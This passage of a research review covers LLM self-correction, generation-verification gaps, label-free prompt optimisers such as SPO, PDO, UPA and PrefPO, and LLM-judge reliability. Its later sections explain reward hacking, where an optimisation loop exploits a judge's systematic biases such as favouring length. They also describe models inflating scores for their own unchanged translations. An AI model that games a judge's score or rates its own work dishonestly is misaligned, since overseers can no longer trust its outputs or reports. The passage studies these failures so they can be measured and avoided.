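Huang, Block and colleagues use the term sharpening for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it rates most highly. The simplest rating is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. A model that always picks the most likely next word can miss the most likely answer. Suppose it gives a probability of 60% to a first word that leads to ten equally likely answers, and 40% to another that leads to one particular answer nine times out of ten. The model picks the 60% word and ends up with an answer that has a probability of 6%, missing the one that has 36%.

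In tests with seven models and six tasks, drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat choosing word by word. This works only if good answers are likely enough to appear among the samples and the rating favours them. When a model is confident in a false answer, this method makes that answer more common.

### Eight true complaints and eight false ones

Even a critic with real knowledge can do harm. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 questions right. Its critic catches 40% of the errors and wrongly faults 10% of the correct answers. That gives $0.4 \times 20 = 8$ true complaints and $0.1 \times 80 = 8$ false ones. In general, with accuracy $a$, a catch rate $c$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the share of complaints that are true is

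$$\frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a)+fa}.$$

The same critic does worse as the solver improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to fault. When the solver is 95% accurate, the critic makes 2 true complaints and 9.5 false ones, so only about 17% of its complaints are true.

| Solver's accuracy | True complaints per 100 answers | False complaints | Accuracy if every complaint changes the answer | Accuracy of the answers without complaints |
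|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 65% | 60% |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 2 | 9.5 | 87.5% | 97% |

The fourth column assumes that each true complaint leads to a correct answer and each false one makes a correct answer wrong. If so, revision stops helping at 80% accuracy. The last column shows a safer use of the same critic. If the solver writes several answers to each question, the critic can discard the doubtful ones instead of rewriting them, which still helps at 80% accuracy.

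*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about materials science, shows the pattern in real data. Across five models without extended reasoning, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the main cause was that the critic reported a fault that did not exist. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, which would be consistent with the easy questions having more correct answers to spoil.

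A false complaint can do more damage in prompt optimisation, where it may become a rule for every later message.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from filtering its own answers. They call this the generation-verification gap. If $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of model $f$, and $f_{\text{kept}}$ stands for the answers that remain after the model has scored and filtered them, then

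$$\text{gap} = J(f_{\text{kept}}) - J(f).$$

In the example above, the gap is 5.7 points if each answer to each question has an independent 80% chance of being right. If the solver instead always gets the same 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong, the gap is zero. The critic may recognise the wrong answers, but it has no better ones to choose. A positive gap therefore requires a solver whose answers to the same question vary and a critic that can tell the better ones from the worse.

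Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models released in 2023 and 2024. On mathematics, the medium-sized and large models gained from filtering their own answers when they reasoned before scoring them, while the smallest models generally gained nothing. On 4-by-4 sudoku, the largest Qwen-2 model improved from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller versions did not improve. Checking a finished sudoku is simple in principle, but filtering helps only if the model can do the checking.

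On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. Recognising a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it, so a model that has learned something false will probably give it as an answer and then accept it when checking.

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap also shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The answers became less varied too, perhaps because the filter dropped rare but correct ones. For two of the models, part of the first round's improvement came just from following the required answer format, a familiar source of gains in prompt optimisation.

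The gap widened when a more capable model replaced the critic and narrowed when one replaced the solver. A critic that catches a weak solver's mistakes may therefore miss those of a stronger solver.

### Self-correction in 2023

In Self-Refine, a 2023 method by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, then repeatedly criticises and revises it. On a task that required writing a text with all of about 30 given words, the reported score rose from 44% to 67%.

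Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the starting score was low because the first prompt lacked instructions that the request for feedback contained. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and Self-Refine's feedback then lowered this to 75.1%. The earlier gain was real, but the model scored higher with the improved prompt and one call than it had with seven calls of self-correction.

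The same researchers also tested reasoning. The model answered, reviewed its answer and tried again, for up to two rounds. For the last column of this table, the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Self-correction, no labels | Self-correction, labels decide when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
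| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

With labels, every loss became a gain, mainly because the model kept its correct answers. On the multiple-choice commonsense questions, labels also let the model guess again after a wrong answer. Rewording the review request sometimes reduced GPT-4 Turbo's losses but never produced a gain.

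Extra attempts helped more than debate did. On grade-school maths, GPT-3.5 scored 88.2% with a majority vote over nine separate answers, and 83.0% when copies of the model debated and produced the same number of answers. Majority voting draws out what the model knows without any criticism. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) likewise finds a positive generation-verification gap on three test sets when the only verifier is a majority vote.

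### Newer models and checkable answers

These results date from a time when models had little training in reasoning at length. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models and found gains on most tasks. The largest gains were on SAT puzzles, in which the model has to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires going down the list. The table gives results for the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that vary in how easily a model can check its answers. "Spoiled" is the share of all questions on which a right answer became wrong.

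| Model | SAT: first answer (%) | Revised | Spoiled | BBEH: first answer (%) | Revised | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 2.1 | 27.8 | 26.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 0.4 | 39.0 | 42.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 0.4 | 42.0 | 47.8 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 2.9 |

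Claude Haiku 4.5 revised none of its correct SAT answers into wrong ones, but it did so with 38% of its correct BBEH answers. When an answer can be checked, the false alarm rate in the earlier calculation stays close to zero, so revision helps even at 97% accuracy.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy the answers to each BBEH task were to verify. Tasks with higher ratings tended to show larger average gains (a rank correlation of 0.65). Revision had little effect or made results worse on tasks that rated low for both verifiability and reasoning, such as recommending a film.

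When a task is a matter of taste, the critic has no clear point at which to stop revising. In Codenames, a word game, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to review its clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the first one in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Nearly any clue could be different, and the request alone seems to have been enough to prompt a change. The other four models improved at the same game, so this failure isn't inevitable.

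Stav and colleagues did not test how much the models would have gained from using the same computation to make more first attempts. On SAT, the models almost never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which suggests that they were really checking their answers. A majority vote over more first attempts might have matched the smaller gains on other tasks.

Models that reason at length before they answer already try to correct themselves, with mixed success. *FoE* (2026) studies responses in which such a model works out one solution and then tries others. In the first solution, 67.1% of the attempts to correct an error fixed it. In later solutions, most attempts only appeared to fix the error or left it in place. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) is more favourable. All the models it tested sometimes recovered from errors researchers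 had planted in their reasoning, though all except DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

A model may find a planted error more easily than one it made itself. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and fixing an error as separate skills. Two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper's explanation is that strong models make few shallow errors, and their deeper ones are hard to correct. Training can improve reflection, but *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) uses correct answers to choose which of the model's critiques to train on, so the training depends on outside evidence even if the model later works alone.

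### Higher scores for the same translation

A self-feedback loop also needs a way to judge whether a revision is better than the original. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate, criticise and revise for ten rounds, keeping a revision only when the model gave it a higher score. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. They define self-bias as the average amount by which a model's score for its own work exceeds the work's true quality.

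A human rater scored 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before and after the ten rounds. GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, but the translations did not measurably improve. One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. GPT-4 first translated this as four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human scored the translation −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but the error about diabetes remained. The human score was still −11, while GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect 0.

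Part of this inflation arises because any selection by score favours answers that scored well by luck, which would happen even if the judge had no preference for its own work. The models did seem to prefer their own work, since bias also rose when they only paraphrased another system's translations. The revisions did not make the translations more accurate, but automatic measures showed gains in fluency and ease of understanding.

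The model often had the knowledge it seemed to lack. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a feedback program that could read a reference translation but passed on only the place, type and severity of each error. With this help, GPT-4 got the mice right in two revisions, and the human score rose to −1. GPT-4 could already translate the sentence but had not noticed what was wrong with its translation.

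### Finding the real cause of a mistake

To edit a prompt, a model has to work out why an answer was wrong, as well as whether it was. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to criticise and rewrite prompts for weaker models. In one experiment, they replaced the weaker model's real mistakes with invented ones, but still gave GPT-4 the correct answers. The resulting prompts did about as well as those based on real mistakes on three of four tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth, counting objects. This suggests that GPT-4's critiques depended little on the actual mistakes.

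GPT-4's critiques seem to have been guesses based on general knowledge of the task. For object counting, a common criticism was that the solver might not count "a" or "an" as one. This accounted for 20% of critiques for one solver, 23% for another and 12% when the mistakes were invented. GPT-4 sometimes repeated it even when the prompt already addressed it. From the second step on, more than half of all critiques repeated an earlier one about the same prompt.

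Some critiques did add useful content to the prompts. Ma and colleagues took prompts that had been through one or two rounds of criticism and searched for better wordings of them. On most tasks, the best results beat those of the same search on the original prompts. Weak solvers were also part of the problem. When the researchers inserted simple instructions, such as to include the word "Alright", GPT-3.5 followed them less than 30% of the time in most steps.

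A model that edits its own prompts needs to predict how a change will affect its answers, and it can get this wrong. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, test whether models can predict their own behaviour, including the effect of changing a prompt. In one case, they added a misleading statement to a maths problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that it would not change their answer, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine runs out of ten and Gemini's in all ten.

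Training on such questions made three smaller models better at them. But models did not consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models did. Qwen, for example, could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Using the same model as solver and critic may therefore give the critic little extra insight into what went wrong.

Zeng and colleagues also tried self-reports in a prompt optimisation loop. A judge model scored ten responses from 0 to 4 for a quality such as correctness or verbosity, using a deliberately poor rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 then edited the rubric using either the judge's scores alongside human scores or the judge's written account of how it had made its decisions. After five rounds, they tested the final rubric on 75 new responses.

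For every judge without the special training, including Claude Opus 4.5, the judge's own account led to a worse rubric than the outcome data did. Opus 4.6 edited the rubric to resolve conflicts that the accounts described but that had not caused the errors. With training, the best version of each of the three smaller models gave accounts that led to a better rubric than the data did. However, Zeng and colleagues chose the best of 13 versions by how far the account outperformed the data, which makes such a result more likely, and they describe the effects as small.

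One published case, in which GPT-OSS-20B judged verbosity, gives another reason for caution. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Judge | Editor receives outcome data | Editor receives the judge's account |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 0.427 | 0.813 |
| With training | 2.800 | 0.613 |

Training the judge slightly improved the result from its own account. Most of the reversal comes from the outcome data becoming far less useful, because Opus 4.6 kept misreading what the scale measured. The best of the four results still came from using the untrained judge with outcome data.

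The judge's account also drew on outside evidence, because the judge saw the human scores before writing it. In the first round, the untrained judge reported that the human scores in its examples were all 2, and Opus 4.6 rewrote the rubric with 2 as the default. In the original rubric, 4 meant "excellent", so neither model could have inferred from it that people would give 2 to a response of ordinary length.

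## Improving prompts without correct answers

Suppose the shop has thousands of customer messages but no staff to label them. It can still run two prompts on the same messages and have a language model judge which set of answers is better. Several recent optimisers do this in a loop. After each comparison, they either keep the winning prompt or rewrite the losing one. They then compare the new prompt with an earlier one, and repeat until the budget runs out.

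### What the loop takes for granted

Comparing the outputs of two prompts can show which is better only if the difference in quality affects those outputs. Suppose two prompts sort customer messages, and only one has a rule for returned goods. If they are tested on ten messages about late parcels, both will probably give the same answers, and even a perfect judge couldn't tell from those answers which prompt is better.

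The judge must also be able to identify the better output. Without information about the shop's filing rules, its choice between "billing" and "returns" for the returned shoes is only a guess, as is the critic's in self-correction.

Finally, wins on the sampled inputs must carry over to other inputs. Say a new prompt gives the better answer on 60% of messages and the old one on 40%. With a perfect judge and three random messages, the new prompt wins the majority only 65% of the time. With 25 messages, it wins 85% of the time. If the judge picks the better answer only 80% of the time, the new prompt's chance of winning on any one message is

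$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56,$$

and its chance of winning the majority of three is 59%, not much better than a coin toss. Using more messages reduces the effect of luck. It doesn't help if the judge is wrong more often than right, because a larger sample then makes the worse prompt more likely to win.

### One challenger at a time

*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented a very simple version called SPO. It runs a starting prompt, such as an instruction to think step by step, on three questions. The editor reads the prompt and its outputs and writes a new prompt without a separate critique. The judge compares the new prompt's outputs with the old ones four times in random order, and SPO keeps the winning prompt for the next round. Each round takes eight model calls, and SPO returns the latest winner after ten rounds.

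SPO used GPT-4o-mini as both solver and judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the editor. It used no labels, even to choose the final prompt. On five benchmarks, its prompts averaged 66.9%, compared with 63.8% for step-by-step prompting and 66.6% for OPRO, the best of five optimisers that used labels. SPO cost about $0.15 per benchmark, compared with $2.71 to $13.14 for the other optimisers.

This result doesn't show that the judge's opinion is as good as labels. The five optimisers with labels improved on step-by-step prompting by only 0.1 to 2.8 points, so labels helped little on these tasks, at least as those methods used them. Some of SPO's gain may not have needed a judge either, since Melcer and colleagues improved prompts on two tasks by having a model rewrite them without feedback.

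Xiang and colleagues accept that they can't fully remove the judge's biases, but argue that the biases don't affect the overall trend because the verdict is only a reference for the next round. In their algorithm, however, the verdict also determines which prompt the editor revises next and which one the user receives.

### Duelling bandits

SPO drops a prompt after one lost comparison, even if the loss was bad luck. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, instead keep a pool of prompts and treat the choice between them as a duelling bandit problem. The gambler in ProTeGi's bandit problem got a score from each pull of a slot machine, but in a duelling bandit problem the gambler picks two machines and learns only which one did better.

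Suppose the shop has three prompts, and the judge has compared each pair on 20 messages. Each row gives one prompt's wins.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Opponents beaten | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt A** | – | 12 | 11 | 2 | 57.5% |
| **Prompt B** | 8 | – | 16 | 1 | 60% |
| **Prompt C** | 9 | 4 | – | 0 | 32.5% |

Prompt A beats both others, which makes it the Condorcet winner. B has won more duels in total, but mostly against C, the weakest prompt. There isn't always a Condorcet winner. If C had beaten A by 11 to 9, for example, each prompt would have beaten one other. The Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) therefore picks the prompt that beats the most opponents (the Copeland winner) and breaks ties by overall win rate, which would favour B in this example.

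A pool of 20 prompts has 190 pairs, so the 750 duels in one of PDO's standard runs would give each pair fewer than four if it spread them evenly. PDO uses a method called double Thompson sampling to concentrate on the duels that matter. For a pair with $w$ wins and $l$ losses, it draws a plausible win rate at random from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(w+1,\; l+1).$$

After B's 16 wins and 4 losses against C, there is a 0.4% chance that the draw will favour C. After A's 11 wins and 9 losses, the chance that the draw will favour A's opponent is 33%. For the next duel, PDO picks the prompt that beats the most opponents in these draws. PDO then uses a second set of draws to choose the opponent that looks most likely to win, from those the first prompt hasn't clearly beaten. Most duels are therefore close contests between strong prompts. Twice during the run, PDO replaces the ten weakest prompts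 with variations on the top three.

### How PDO performed, and how good its judge was

In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B filled every role, which makes PDO the purest case of self-feedback among these methods. Wu and colleagues compared PDO with SPO, two standard reasoning prompts and no prompt on 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. PDO scored highest on 13 tasks. Its largest lead was on a task that involves tracking seven objects as people swap them, where it scored 64.1% and the next best method scored 54.3%. On two other tasks, its prompts did slightly worse than no prompt.

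These results used no labels before the final test. Wu and colleagues also reported results where they chose among the same candidate prompts by accuracy on labelled examples. On a task about recognising geometric shapes, this raised the test score from 59.8% to 71.2%, so the search had already found a much better prompt that the judge failed to pick.

To see why, Wu and colleagues measured how often the judge chose the correct answer when two prompts gave different ones.

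| Judge | Geometric shapes | Tracking seven objects | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 98% | 99% |

In another test, PDO had to choose among 20 fixed prompts of known accuracy. With a perfect judge, it found the best prompt by the fourth round. With Llama as the judge, its top-ranked prompt reached second place in true accuracy on the tracking task, but stayed between sixth and eighth on geometric shapes, and more duels didn't solve the problem. Replacing Llama with Claude as the judge raised the accuracy of the prompts PDO found for geometric shapes.

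When two prompts give the same answer, PDO's judge compares their reasoning. These verdicts were less reliable, so PDO can give them less weight, for example by counting 0.7 of a win for the winner and 0.3 for the loser. Comparing reasoning also makes it less safe to assume that a prompt's quality shows in its outputs, because a prompt that produces clearer reasoning on one question may not produce more correct answers on others.

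PDO also did well on open-ended questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries with answers written by people. For these questions, Llama both guided the search and gave the final scores, from 1 to 5, so it might have favoured prompts it had already chosen. To check this, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from PDO and ten from SPO and had four other models score the saved answers. PDO led by 0.18 points when Llama scored the answers and by 0.09 to 0.20 points when the other models did.

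The scoring models were given the reference answers, which also makes it less likely that the lead comes from a shared bias towards a particular style. In a small further test, ten volunteers compared 20 pairs of answers that Llama had scored differently, and on average 87% of them preferred the answer Llama had scored higher. The lead over SPO therefore looks real, but it is small.

Wu and colleagues also compared duels with a simpler approach, in which the judge scores each prompt's answers separately. Duels picked the better prompt in seven out of eight cases. A judge can still compare two answers directly even if its scores drift up or down.

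### A tree with a tournament at the end

*UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) arranges prompts in a tree. In each of 100 rounds, its Unsupervised Prompt Agent picks a promising prompt, and the editor writes a revised version as its child. The judge uses a five-point scale to compare the child's answers to five questions with its parent's. It reads each pair of answers in both orders, because language models often favour the answer they read first.

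Every prompt has then faced its own parent but not the prompts on other branches. To compare them, UPA uses the same formula as a reward model. If a prompt beats its parent with probability $\pi$, its estimated quality is higher than the parent's by

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

UPA adds these steps along each branch. A child that beats the starting prompt 60% of the time gains 0.41, and a grandchild that beats the child 70% of the time gains another 0.85. The total of about 1.25 implies that the grandchild would beat the starting prompt 78% of the time. The uncertainty also adds up along the branch, so UPA lowers the rating of prompts with little evidence behind them. It then compares every pair of the top five prompts on a separate sample of ten questions.

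GPT-4o-mini was the solver and judge, and GPT-4o was the editor. Peng and colleagues used the same five benchmarks as Xiang and colleagues, reran PDO, and copied the other scores. The SPO row reports the version that used GPT-4o as its editor.

| Score (%) | Graduate science | Exam maths | Political lies | Pronouns | Navigation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 41.6 | 44.5 | 65.4 | 77.8 | 89.7 | 63.8 |
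| TextGrad, with labels | 40.2 | 44.4 | 65.7 | 78.0 | 91.3 | 63.9 |
| OPRO, with labels | 43.3 | 46.1 | 67.6 | 80.2 | 95.8 | 66.6 |
| SPO | 41.8 | 45.3 | 66.9 | 81.1 | 96.3 | 66.3 |
| PDO | 43.6 | 47.7 | 67.9 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 67.5 |
| UPA | 45.5 | 52.1 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 98.0 | 69.3 |

UPA chose its final prompts without labels, but Peng and colleagues compared search settings by accuracy on labelled questions. A user without labels would therefore have to reuse their settings.

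UPA's average score depended on how it chose the final prompt. Returning the prompt with the highest win rate against its parent gave an average of 64.7%, less than a point above the starting prompt, while UPA's own selection procedure gave 69.3%. With about 100 prompts and five questions each, the highest win rate is likely to be partly luck, and a prompt can also look good because its parent was bad.

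SPO has no such procedure. When Peng and colleagues raised its budget roughly tenfold, to about UPA's $1.41 per benchmark, it averaged 65.2%, slightly less than with its usual budget, possibly because each extra round gives a worse prompt another chance to replace a better one by luck.

The gains shrink on stronger models. Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5 with the prompts written for GPT-4o-mini. UPA's prompts averaged 91.4% and SPO's 90.4%, compared with 90.7% for the step-by-step prompt and 90.0% for no prompt. This tests how well the prompts transfer. Optimising directly for GPT-5 might do better, but these benchmarks left little room for improvement.

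### PrefPO, with labels and without

In each round, *PrefPO* draws two prompts at random from a pool and runs both. A judge compares the outputs without seeing the prompts, so a prompt gains no advantage from merely sounding good. The judge returns a preference and written feedback, which an editor uses to rewrite the losing prompt instead of the winner. The new prompt joins the pool, and the old ones stay. Rewriting the loser can still produce the best prompt so far, since the feedback describes what the winner did better.

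PrefPO can run with or without labels. With labels, the judge receives the correct answer beside each output. Without them, it receives only the questions, the outputs and a short description of what counts as a good answer. GPT-4o was the solver, and GPT-5 was the judge and editor. On nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, PrefPO averaged 87.5% with labels and 83.9% without. GEPA, which uses labels, scored 87.0%. PrefPO's results with and without labels were close on six of the nine tasks. The table shows three of those and the three with large gaps.

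| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-5, plain prompt | PrefPO without labels | PrefPO with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 68.8 | 100.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| Formal fallacies | 87.2 | 98.0 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| Causal judgement | 72.2 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| Film recommendation | 73.2 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 85.9 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 82.0 | 80.7 | 91.5 |
| Disambiguation | 54.8 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 81.8 |

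Only PrefPO's judge and editor worked without labels. After 15 rounds, PrefPO chose the final prompt by its accuracy on a labelled validation set, usually of 100 examples. The 83.9% therefore doesn't show what PrefPO would achieve if the judge also chose the final prompt.

GPT-5 could work out nearly every answer on logical deduction and formal fallacies, so labels added little. But labels also made no difference on causal judgement, where GPT-5 was right only 71% of the time, so knowing the answers can't be the whole explanation. Even the version with labels improved on the plain prompt by only four points on that task.

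PrefPO's judge also did badly on Disambiguation, the pronoun task on which the average edit without labels made the prompt worse. Without labels, it picked the better prompt 54% of the time when given five examples and 45% when given 50, even though ties counted as correct. More unlabelled examples didn't help, as one would expect from a judge that can't identify the right answers. With labels, its accuracy rose from 54% to 90%.

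The final prompts for this task still beat GPT-4o's plain prompt by 13 points. Two other features of the experiment probably explain this. One of the two starting prompts already included an instruction to think step by step, and the labelled validation set was then used to pick the best of 17 prompts.

*PrefPO* reports a much better result on IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 requests with constraints such as a word limit or a banned letter. GPT-4o had failed each one at least once in 20 attempts. The judge picked the better prompt 82% of the time, and the average edit raised the pass rate by 13.6 points. After rewriting, 82.4% of the requests passed in all 20 attempts, compared with 84.5% for TextGrad, though some passed because the new prompt was stricter than the task required.

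*PrefPO* calls this experiment entirely label-free, but chose each final prompt by its pass rate over 20 attempts. If the benchmark's checking programs measured that rate, the selection used ground truth.

### Self-feedback or help from a stronger model?

GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-4o, so part of PrefPO's gain may come from GPT-5's knowledge and better writing. An experiment on IFEval-Hard, with GPT-4o always as the solver, gives an idea of how much. The table shows the share of requests that passed in all 20 attempts.

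| | GPT-4o edits | GPT-5 edits |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o judges** | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| **GPT-5 judges** | 74.3% | 83.8% |

GPT-4o achieved most of the improvement with its own feedback. A stronger editor then helped about twice as much as a stronger judge. Peng and colleagues also found that UPA benefited more from a stronger editor than from a stronger judge. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the average rose from 63.8% to 66.5%. Using GPT-4o as the editor raised it to 69.3%, so about half of UPA's gain depended on the stronger editor. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 added at most 0.3 points.

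This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that a better judge made a large difference on geometric shapes. But Llama's verdicts on that task were close to random guesses, which left a lot of room for improvement, while Peng and colleagues report an average over five benchmarks. UPA also has its judge compare each pair twice and compares the finalists again on new questions, so a weak judge may affect the results less.

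### Tasks with no single correct answer

The same idea appeared earlier in work on alignment, which here means making a model helpful, honest and safe. Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, asked whether a prompt could replace the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Their method rewrites the general instructions and the sample answers the model reads before each question. The evaluating model scores answers instead of comparing them. For each question, it picks relevant criteria from a list or proposes new ones, scores the answer on each and explains the scores.

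In their example, a user asks for average December temperatures in US states, and the model replies with a list of numbers. The evaluator scores the answer 5 for helpfulness, 4 for factuality and 2 for admitting its limitations. The editor adds to the prompt that the model has no access to real-time data and should say when it is relying on general knowledge. A beam search like ProTeGi's repeats this step.

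GPT-4 Turbo scored the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth. Without any assistant training, Mistral 7B scored 2.10 with a basic prompt and 4.06 with the optimised one, while its trained version scored 3.66 with a basic prompt. Llama 2 70B also beat its trained version, by 4.23 to 4.07. Llama 3 8B didn't, scoring 3.88 against 4.07, so the claim that optimised prompts beat training does not hold for every model.

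Singla and colleagues used no human preference data in the search, but a language model also did the final scoring. The scores show that one model's judgement can guide a search towards answers that another model rates highly. They don't measure whether people would like those answers as much. UPA's results on writing, role play and humanities questions have the same limitation. An LLM judge preferred GPT-5's answers with UPA's prompts to its answers without them in 55% to 68% of comparisons, and each category had only ten test questions.

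### When the assumptions hold

An LLM judge is most useful when it can check an output against an explicit constraint, as in IFEval-Hard, or against an answer it can work out for itself, as GPT-5 could for logical deduction. If it can do neither, it may reward presentation instead. Peng and colleagues print one verdict on a chemistry question about ranking seven ions. The judge preferred a response in which the model worked out its own ranking and then chose option C as the closest match. Option C agrees with that ranking in two of the seven positions, while option B agrees in five. The judge praised the response as structured and clear, and didn't mention that option B was closer.

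The sampled inputs must also reveal differences between prompts and resemble the inputs the chosen prompt will later handle. Peng and colleagues recommend repeating the optimisation if the questions change. Because a prompt can more easily win by luck in a long search, the final choice needs more comparisons than each step of the search, preferably on new inputs.

The shop could meet the first of these conditions by giving the judge its filing policy. If goods on their way back count as returns under the policy, the judge can check "billing" against that rule, much as it would check a word limit. The policy is information from outside the model, and staff can write it in an afternoon without labelling any messages. However, it won't cover every case, and it is not ground truth about any particular message.

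## How the loop comes to please its judge instead of doing the task

A judge will overrate some answers even when it is given the shop's filing policy. If the shop used the judge once, it would get a few wrong verdicts. In a loop, the selector keeps the prompts that score highest, which can include prompts whose answers the judge overrates. The editor then rewrites those prompts, and the next round again favours the ones that benefit from the judge's mistakes. Reward hacking is a rise in the score that comes from such mistakes while the task is done no better, or worse.

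### True quality, proxy score and the gap

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses one set of definitions for retraining a model, picking among its answers and rewriting its prompt. Let $\pi$ be the solver with a particular prompt, $R(x,y)$ the real worth of answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\hat R(x,y)$ the judge's score for that answer. Averaging over inputs and answers gives the true quality $J$, the proxy score $\hat J$ and the proxy gap $g$:

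$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)],\qquad \hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\hat R(x,y)],\qquad g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

Suppose the judge approves 80% of the sorted messages and the shop's staff would approve 70%, a gap of 10 points. A new prompt raises the judge's figure to 90% but lowers the staff's to 65%. The gap is now 25 points, and the loop keeps the worse prompt. Without labels, the shop knows only $\hat J$, so the change looks like an improvement.

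Wahi treats a rising judge score $\hat J$ with falling task performance $J$ as the clearest sign that the loop is exploiting the judge. An exploit can also leave $J$ unchanged or be present from the start. The size of the gap between $\hat J$ and $J$ means little by itself because it depends on the judge's scale.

### Which errors a loop can exploit

If a generous judge adds the same constant $c$ to every score, then $\hat R = R + c$, and the selector makes the same choices it would make with a perfect judge. An answer that deserves 4 out of 5 still beats one that deserves 3, however large $c$ is. The constant matters only if the loop compares scores with a fixed threshold, for example by stopping at 4.5, or mixes scores from different judges.

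Random error does more harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a score $\hat X$ that equals the true quality $X$ plus unrelated noise $Z$. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a candidate with score $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

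When noise makes scores vary as much as real differences in quality do, a prompt that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The winning score is too high, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Running more tests averages out any noise that differs from one test to the next.

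A judge's errors are dangerous when they consistently favour some kinds of answer over others. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were also better. The model learns to reward length, and keeps doing so after extra words have stopped improving the answer. Running more tests doesn't correct the error, because the judge makes the same mistake every time, and an editor can always ask for longer answers. GPT-4 made this kind of error in Xu and colleagues' experiment, when it rewarded its own translations for mere changes of wording.

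### Reward models, the earlier case

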